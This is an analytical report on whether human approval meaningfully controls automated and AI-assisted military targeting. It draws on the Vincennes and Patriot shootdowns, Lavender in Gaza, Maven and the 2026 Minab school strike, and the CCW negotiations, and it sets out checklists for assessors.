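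Researchers therefore trained officers to look for evidence that conflicted with their explanation and to consider other explanations. In tests, trained officers noticed more of the conflicts. Other training taught team members to pass on information before being asked, and to review and correct their own teamwork. Designers also built a prototype display that showed a track's history and the evidence for and against possible identifications. Simulations with experienced officers gave encouraging results. Such a display would have shown the person deciding that the airliner was climbing steadily.

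### Two Patriot engagements

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly at them. The battery's transponder query received no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) states that the crew had about one minute to decide, and concludes that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

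The board of inquiry traced the error to several earlier decisions. Programmers had based the missile criteria on weapons available worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could match the criteria. The battery had not received one set of transponder codes, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and lacked a full picture of nearby aircraft. The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. US Central Command found that they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

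Commanders then kept launchers on standby to allow a second look before any shot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

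A press report in the AI Incident Database on Central Command's findings gives a different origin for the track. According to that report, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the coordinating headquarters then labelled the jet's path as a missile track. In both accounts, the headquarters did not correct the battery's error.

Neither loss quite fits the description in Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which cites both as errors caused by having to veto an attack quickly. By the Ministry of Defence's account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director did not realise that the order would start an engagement, and so did not know there was anything to veto. More time would have helped the crew in the Tornado case, but the director first needed to know which mode the batteries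 were in.

### Rare errors among thousands of friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor fit for these conditions.

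Even a system that rarely makes errors can give unreliable missile warnings when few of the objects in the sky are missiles. Suppose it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile. It then gives nine true warnings and about two false ones, so about 18% of its warnings are false, which is close to the actual result. A crew told that the system is right about 99.995% of friendly sorties would have little idea how often to doubt a warning.

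The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted transponder system performed very poorly. The problem had already appeared in training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. Patriot batteries also shared too little information with other air defence systems. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

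### Why supervising automation requires more expertise

Hawley argues that the Army treated Patriot's automatic mode as a setting to turn on, although it changed the operators' job. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley says early studies had found the mode unsuitable against aircraft. After its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, however, the Army came to rely on it, then cut training and used less experienced crews.

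A supervisor has to know how to carry out an engagement, as a manual operator does, and also how the software classifies a track, which situations can fool it, and what will happen after each command. As in Bainbridge's process plants, the cases left to the person are the hardest. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the console.

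Before 2003, the Army had trained Patriot crews largely through rote drills. Someone who has memorised the response to a missile symbol will repeat the computer's mistake if the symbol is wrong. Hawley recommends training operators on difficult cases that teach them when to trust the system and when to look further, then keeping them in the job long enough to become expert. Under its personnel practices, the Army moved people to other jobs too soon for that.

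Hawley had warned about many of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had an interest in seeing the losses as confirmation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that training had encouraged crews to trust the system. The argument is weaker on the remedy. After 2003, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to query the system's classifications, yet Hawley reports that crews still made the same kinds of error in tests when events didn't follow the script. The Berlin students who learned to catch only the kind of failure they had practised showed a similar limitation. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon at all.

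Removing the automation has drawbacks too. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorisation, so the restriction in effect removed Patriot from combat. He still supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot.

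### Trust in people and trust in machines

Both crews trusted too readily, although the *Vincennes* is usually cited as an example of distrust and Patriot as one of overtrust. Officers on the *Vincennes* accepted their colleagues' reports, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a computer's symbol. In each case the information matched what they expected, and they had little time or means to check it. Telling the *Vincennes* crew to trust their equipment might not have helped, since a misleading transponder readout had started the error. Giving the Patriot crews more control would not have been enough if they still could not see where friendly aircraft were.

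Both organisations also added an approval step that brought in no new information. The naval commander in the Gulf heard only the ship's own account. Keeping Patriot launchers on standby delayed a shot, but gave nobody a better way to check whether the track was real.

Supervising a machine has to fit the way an army already commands people. For *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one civilian expert. Several were particularly concerned about the increasing range, precision and speed of modern weapons. That concern could strengthen demand for faster decisions. *From Tools to Teammates* argues that officers' shared beliefs shape both what an army expects from new technology and how readily it adapts. It cites the French Army of 1940, which had good tanks but doubted that conscripts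 could use them in offensive operations.

They also connect trust in machines with mission command, in which commanders state the goal and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. A human subordinate can ask what an unclear order means. The Patriot batteries in automatic mode fired as soon as a launcher was ready, whatever the tactical director had intended. An army used to trusting subordinates may therefore need to give more explicit orders when a machine will carry them out.

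### Questions for an assessor

The two cases suggest questions that an assessor can answer from orders, rosters, exercise plans and interviews.

| Question | What to examine | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who may say no? | Who can stop an attack at each stage, and how a junior operator reaches them | Only the busiest person can stop it |
| What would clear a target? | Identification rules, tested with a harmless target | Every possible observation is consistent with an attack |
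| What does the second approver know? | Their data links and sources | They hear only the first person's conclusion |
| Does everyone know the current mode? | Separate answers from each operator about what the next command will do | The answers differ |
| What happens to those who refuse? | Records of attacks that people stopped, and their later treatment | People face consequences only for failing to fire |
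| Who practises failures? | Exercise scripts, and who attends | Every alarm in training is real, or senior officers stay away |
| Who records near misses? | False tracks, cancelled engagements and what changed afterwards | Operators remember incidents that the training staff have never heard of |

An exercise is the best way to find out whether people can say no. The organisers can give a junior operator evidence that a target is civilian, time how long the evidence takes to reach the commander, and see what the commander does with it. It is not enough for the commander to acknowledge the evidence. Rogers acknowledged the suggestion that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but the investigation describes no attempt to follow it up.

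To find out what happens to people who refuse, an assessor should compare the penalties for wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire. The Navy reprimanded the captain of the *Stark* after the ship failed to defend itself. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crist issued a letter of censure to the senior air defence officer for failing to verify the reports, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Officers could reasonably conclude that holding fire put their careers at greater risk. Penalising wrongful shots would not fully solve the problem, though. An Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

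Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and the people involved can still describe them. On 8 June 1988, less than a month before the *Vincennes* shootdown, a British Airways flight turned as an American warship had instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, and the US embassy apologised. Yet in July Fogarty found that ships' warnings still did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. Patriot crews had near misses too. The Register (2004) quotes an account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running into a control station and shouting "Don't shoot!" An assessor should pick one such incident and find out who learned of it, what they changed, and whether the next crew practised the change.

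## Examining human approval in AI-assisted targeting

The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews each had to judge one aircraft within minutes. In Gaza and Iran, intelligence staff have had to judge hundreds of people and buildings, using software that scores the evidence or proposes targets. People approved the resulting strikes, but neither Israel nor the United States has published the logs that would show what those people looked at before approving them. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews with unnamed officers and officials, and official findings could still contradict some of it.

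### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published the best-known account in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that early in the war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's output, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. According to +972, officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

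If the 10% figure is right, about 100 of every 1,000 people the system marked were not militants. Checking that a target was male would have removed only the women among them. A male rescue worker, or a man who had bought a militant's old phone, would have passed that check. Giving officers 40 seconds instead of 20 would not have helped unless they looked at evidence about what the person did.

The officers who gave these approvals may have been following policy rather than showing automation bias. According to +972, the army authorised the use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding that the system was about 90% accurate. An officer who knew this and followed the policy judged the system's accuracy correctly. In that case, the decision to examine is the commanders' acceptance of a 10% error rate for lethal strikes, which an individual officer could not change by taking more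 care.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts examine each target independently. In a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, sources said that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some personnel attacked without any human-derived confirmation.

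A 20-second check could have been the last step of a longer review if a colleague had already corroborated the name, but otherwise it was the whole review. Practice may have differed between units or from week to week. The military accepts that Lavender exists and that analysts use it. The dispute is over whether its output served as a target list, how long people spent on each name, and how often it was wrong.

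The army could settle part of this dispute by publishing how many names officers rejected. Suppose the system was wrong in 10% of cases and officers rejected 1% of its names. Even if every rejection was correct, officers would have missed nine-tenths of the errors.

### What Maven did in the Iran war

Palantir's Maven Smart System lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program. It combines satellite imagery, radar and other data, and can suggest targets, rank them and propose munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

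The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a think tank's count reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

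Many people worked on the targets in parallel, and they had selected fixed sites long before, so the average of one target every 86 seconds (a thousand in a day) does not measure the time available to review each one. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. A more serious limit was how many old target files staff could update before the war began.

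Accounts differ on how many of the targets came from AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. These accounts could all be accurate if "suggesting" a target included picking it from an existing list. An assessor should ask whether a system found a new target or picked one from a list, because the person checking it has to establish what a new target is, but whether a listed one has changed.

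Older test results are of little use in assessing this second task. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are a reason to distrust its labels on vehicles seen through cloud, but they don't explain how a building that people had classified years earlier stayed on a target list.

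### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first day of the war, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the same compound.

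Signs of the change had accumulated for a decade. The table draws on satellite analysis by The Washington Post (2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of CNN's reporting (袁, 2026, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*), and a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

| Date | What people could have seen | Source |
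|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and base in one compound | 袁 |
| By early 2016 | Separate entrances to the school | The Washington Post |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area on Google Earth | The Washington Post |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Erfan |
| 2019 | An analyst's note of the changes, in a separate system | The Decoder; Erfan |
| December 2025 | People apparently playing in the yard | 袁 |

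The analyst recorded the changes in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The military built that database, known as MIDB, in the 1980s, and staff still enter much of the data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

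Repeated reviews offer little protection against errors in a record when every reviewer relies on that record. If three reviewers each miss one error in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss about one error in a thousand. But if they all rely on an outdated entry that contains no hint of a school, all three will miss the school. A careful reviewer could have found it only by looking outside the record, for example by comparing old and new images or searching for the address online.

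The record did contain a more general warning, however. Both databases included an instruction to update information on Iranian targets before using it, according to 袁. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so staff first updated the ones that most threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the war began. Two of CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", Cohen reports. The warnings appeared in the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

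If these accounts are right, somebody with authority knew the files were old and chose to proceed, so the failure at this stage was not a lack of information about the entry's age. It is unclear whether the officer who approved this strike saw the warning or saw only a target that had already passed earlier checks.

Two other safeguards might have caught the error. US doctrine includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Centcom used it. The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site, according to Erfan's summary.

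The problem may have extended beyond one school. The Associated Press analyzed satellite imagery and found that other targets struck that day also had features visible from the air that could have identified them as civilian.

### Whether AI caused the Minab strike

Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. They thought AI was unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but the findings summarised beneath it describe overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

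The most specific evidence about AI is that some Centcom personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not flag the Minab file. Treating the lack of an alert as clearance would be an omission error. But Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If Palantir is right about the software's role, these staff were relying on the software for a check that nobody had assigned to it. An assessor can look for this mismatch by asking operators to list the errors their software checks for and comparing their answers with the supplier's specification.

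Speed can't fully explain the mistake, which survived years of unhurried peacetime reviews. It probably mattered at the end, when staff ran out of time to update lower-priority files. Maven may have contributed without misidentifying anything, by letting the force strike so many targets in one day that it reached the files nobody had updated. This is an inference, but it supports the argument in Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that asking only whether AI mistook the school for a military target is too narrow.

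### What the investigations have found

A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Just Security describes the assessment's core finding as a targeting error caused by the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated coding of the site. A general from outside Centcom then investigated, and lawmakers say he submitted a report in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released it.

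Analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this review by early July, and that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review, and that it was delayed because it had to examine failures going back years. Either way, officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

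In September, Bloomberg reported that Palantir had changed Maven after the strike. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule it out, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. By November, the company had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

This could be an improvement, but only if the software can read sources that the target database leaves out. Rechecking the old Minab entry alone would have revealed its age but not the school. Someone also has to act on the flag, and commanders had reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings. Staff who already expected Maven to catch stale data may now check less themselves.

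The military could test the change in an exercise by planting an outdated entry in one system and a conflicting note in another. The organisers would record whether Maven finds the note, who receives the flag, and whether the target stays on the list. They should also count false flags. If the software flags 300 of 1,000 targets and only three have a real problem, tired staff will soon start dismissing the flags.

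### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. It was false. CNN revealed the episode in September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what CNN's four sources described:

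1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
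5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and halted the operation.

Nobody has reported who these officials were or what made them look. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, but boarding a Chinese ship by mistake would certainly have been serious.

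Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may describe the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's conclusion, but not the commanders, who thought they were reading a colleague's work in a familiar format and didn't know there was machine output to distrust. The senior air defence officer on the *Vincennes* made a similar mistake by accepting the operators' reports without looking at the altitude display.

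The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer pasted into an email would still have looked like a chatbot's answer. Once the analyst put it into the standard format, readers lost its provenance, the record of where each claim came from and who had checked it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data comes from.

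The Pentagon already has a principle that its AI systems should be traceable. But according to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and organisations use different systems and safety procedures. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before.

The late discovery does not prove that human review works. A claim about nuclear components on a Chinese ship was likely to attract senior attention, and an interception takes time to prepare. By contrast, the Minab compound was a lower-priority entry among about a thousand targets. If people trace a report to its sources only when it is alarming, they will usually miss similar errors about ordinary buildings.

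### Separating the operator's errors from other causes

These cases involve failures at several levels, and retraining operators would correct only some of them. An assessor who finds a wrong approval can use the following evidence to look for its cause.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The operator had time and contrary evidence within reach but followed the software | The operator, with better training or a better display |
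| Orders | Staff raised doubts or saw warnings, and a superior told them to proceed | The superior, or whoever set the quota |
| Accepted error threshold | Commanders knew the error rate and authorised the system's use anyway | Whoever approved the threshold |
| Stale data | Newer information existed, but the record did not include it | The staff who maintain the database |
| Lost provenance | The approver could not tell who or what had produced a claim | Whoever designs the report and its format |

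A single strike can have several causes. At Minab, the database was out of date, commanders reportedly overrode a warning, and some staff may have relied on software to catch the problem. Naming one cause too early could let people responsible for the others avoid blame. For example, a commander could blame the data, or a supplier could blame human error, when each is only part of the explanation.

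A careful operator can't correct what the display doesn't show, but may still notice that something is missing. An entry that reads "naval facility, confirmed" encourages approval, while "naval facility, based on a 2013 image, update required, conflicting note from 2019" gives the reviewer a reason to stop. Providing the more detailed entry requires only linked databases and a rule that dates and warnings stay attached when staff copy a target from one system to another, and it can be done without AI.

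An assessor can test provenance by picking 20 approved targets at random and asking the unit to trace each one to its original evidence. For every important claim, staff should be able to find the source, its date, and the last person who checked the claim against other evidence. They should also be able to identify which sentences a language model wrote. If they can trace a target only as far as another summary, the people who approved it probably could not have traced it any further.

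### Whether faster processing leaves commanders more time

Military leaders argue that AI strengthens human decisions. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Cooper as saying that the tools help leaders make "the right decisions faster than the enemy". The argument has some merit because software could compare thousands of old entries with recent images or public maps, which might have caught the Minab error.

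Speed and careful checking are also compatible, up to a point. Suppose software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from 3 hours to 10 minutes. Staff could then spend an hour verifying the intelligence for each one and still prepare targets about two and a half times as fast as before.

In Iran, the evidence suggests that commanders used much of the time they saved on more targets. The opening assault was nearly twice the size of the one in 2003, while staff lacked the time to update files that were marked as out of date in their own databases. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If few people know how to question a target file, faster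 software won't make up for the judgment a commander lacks.

Earlier experience doesn't clearly support the military's case either. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. The software may not have caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons. But the finding puts the burden of proof on those who say the tools protect civilians.

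Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should redesign it rather than abandon it. Before allied governments fully integrate AI systems, he wants them to agree on which judgments must remain human.

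A modest redesign would stop any target with an unresolved warning from entering a strike list unless a named officer overrides the warning and records why. In an emergency, the officer could still override a warning within seconds. But if the list contained hundreds of overrides, the commander would know before the strikes began that people had not checked those targets. Investigators would also know from the records who had decided to go ahead.

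## Judging whether human control is meaningful

Experiments and investigations can show how often operators catch a machine's mistakes, but deciding how many they must catch before we can say a person controlled the weapon requires a standard. Most people use meaningful human control, which has no agreed definition, so an assessor has to know what different people mean by it before deciding what to measure.

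### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013 in a paper on UK policy. In a memorandum for diplomats that November, it set out three elements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason an object was proposed as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
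- **Action.** An attack should begin only with a positive action by a person.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The second element is the easiest to verify but the least informative for an assessor. An officer who confirms in 20 seconds that a target is a man satisfies it, because confirming is a positive action. The first element distinguishes judgment from formality, but it doesn't specify what counts as "adequate".

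The United States uses different words. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials say that no single level suits every weapon, and that judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon does not require manual control of it. Because the requirement is about design, a weapon could meet it even if the unit using it is too busy to exercise that judgment. An assessor working under the directive therefore has to examine the unit as well as the equipment.

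### What governments agreed in 2026

A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked whether the law always requires people to control a weapon directly while it selects and engages a target, or whether they can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

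*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it said, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A person should assess the legal obligations, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself. The draft also called for understandable interfaces, training, and measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. But the draft gave no error rate for automation bias and no method for measuring one, so no state could fail the "as much as possible" requirement.

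At the final session, which began on 31 August 2026, delegates argued over a proposal to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Israel objected that the original wording could suggest continuous human control of a weapon in operation, whereas people may exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The UK added that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that the law may require. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

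Singapore objected on practical grounds to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. It said a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when an air defence system faces threats that arrive within seconds. The ICRC partly agreed. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon. However, the ICRC insisted that the limits on a weapon's use were a minimum, while Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC also pointed out that the limits contain no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time.

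The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but states could join that consensus without agreeing on the legal effect of the wording. Earlier that day, according to a second United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood the references to "control and human judgment" as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control.

The report covers weapons capable of identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes this definition broad. Networked sensors and software might count as part of an autonomous weapon because they could feed data to one. An air defence battery that can fire by itself would presumably count even while its crew approves every shot. Software that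 only recommends targets to people who then order a strike seems to fall outside the definition, which may therefore miss much of the targeting that raised concern in Gaza and Iran.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiation but asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. This would rule out targets such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but may carry only civilians by the time a weapon reaches it.

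The CCW's Review Conference then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. In October, its committee chair proposed negotiations that would produce a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The conference works by consensus, so opposition from states including the United States and Russia blocked a treaty mandate. On 21 November, delegates instead gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding (JURIST, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*). Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

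No treaty requires "meaningful human control" by that name, but the existing law on distinction, proportionality and precautions still binds everyone who plans or decides on an attack. None of these texts specifies how much human control is enough, so an assessor has to set a standard and defend it.

### Attempts to make the standard testable

The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranks control in five levels:

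1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it.
5. Software selects and attacks without a person.

Sharkey accepts the second level only if the person has the awareness and time to deliberate, and rejects the third because of automation bias. The scale is quick to apply because a manual usually shows a weapon's level. But the scale ties automation bias to the level alone, and the experiments on displays and training show that the size of the bias also depends on the task and the operator's habits. Two units at the third level could therefore perform very differently.

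Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini use if-then rules to choose among similar levels of control. The human has three jobs: to stop malfunctions from harming civilians, to be someone who can answer for the attack, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. The strictest control applies by default, but states could agree on exceptions based on the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon works, such as letting a ship's gun fire at incoming missiles. The same veto can therefore be acceptable at sea and unacceptable in a town, but the rules don't show whether a particular crew does the three jobs.

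Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) comes closest to a checklist. Kwik, a legal scholar, combined earlier proposals into five facets:

- **Awareness:** people understand the weapon and the situation.
- **Weaponeering:** they choose a suitable weapon and settings for the target.
- **Context control:** they restrict where, when and against what it operates.
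- **Predictability:** they can foresee what it will do.
- **Accountability:** someone can answer for the result.

The facets depend on each other. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and limits, awareness and limits make prediction possible, and accountability depends on all of them. Kwik lists three ways in which awareness fails: ignorance of the system, automation bias, and ignorance of the surroundings. Experiments on operators mostly measure automation bias, so a unit could do well in them and still lose control because a commander left the weapon switched on in the wrong place.

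Users of any checklist also need to understand its words in the same way. Researchers in the Netherlands and Australia investigated this in 2024 through two-hour repertory grid interviews with 12 experts: four in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one from the military. The experts compared eight systems, including an ordinary car, a Reaper drone, an anti-radar loitering munition, a mini drone that uses face recognition to hunt people, and a program that spreads propaganda.

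The 12 experts came up with 156 distinctions between the systems. The researchers grouped 111 of these under 17 shared headings, and another 26 each came from a single expert. No heading was common to all 12 experts. The average overlap between two experts was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what they would score if each named ten distinctions and they shared three. Autonomy, destructiveness and the timing of control came up most often.

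The low overlap probably exaggerates the disagreement, because an expert who didn't mention training may still think it matters. The ratings are better evidence of disagreement. When several experts used the same heading, their ratings of the eight systems differed most for team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training. So two experts could both sign a statement that a crew is "adequately trained" and mean different things. The study had only one military participant, so it shows little about what commanders mean. But the experts' disagreement is a good reason to replace "trained" with a test a crew can pass or fail, such as naming the software's three most common mistakes.

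Several experts also said that they could not judge whether a system was morally permissible without knowing how it had been tested and exactly what conditions it would be used in. An assessor should therefore judge a particular use of a weapon, and expect that judgment to change if the weapon is used differently.

### Control before the operator's decision

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied military targeting, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on the person who operates the weapon. Armed forces spread control over many people. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, and relies on analysts, planners, lawyers and a commander who examined it earlier. If meaningful control required the pilot to see the target, much ordinary bombing would not qualify. The UK raised a related concern in the 2026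 talks, warning that focusing on responsibility at one moment could neglect controls at other stages of a weapon's life.

This is right as a description, so people may still control the weapon even when the score at the console is poor. But spreading control across many people can also hide the fact that nobody has it. Before the Minab strike, several reviewers relied on the same outdated entry, so having more of them added little control. Anyone who claims that control lies in the planning should be able to name the planner, the evidence the planner saw, and the changes that would have led to the attack being cancelled.

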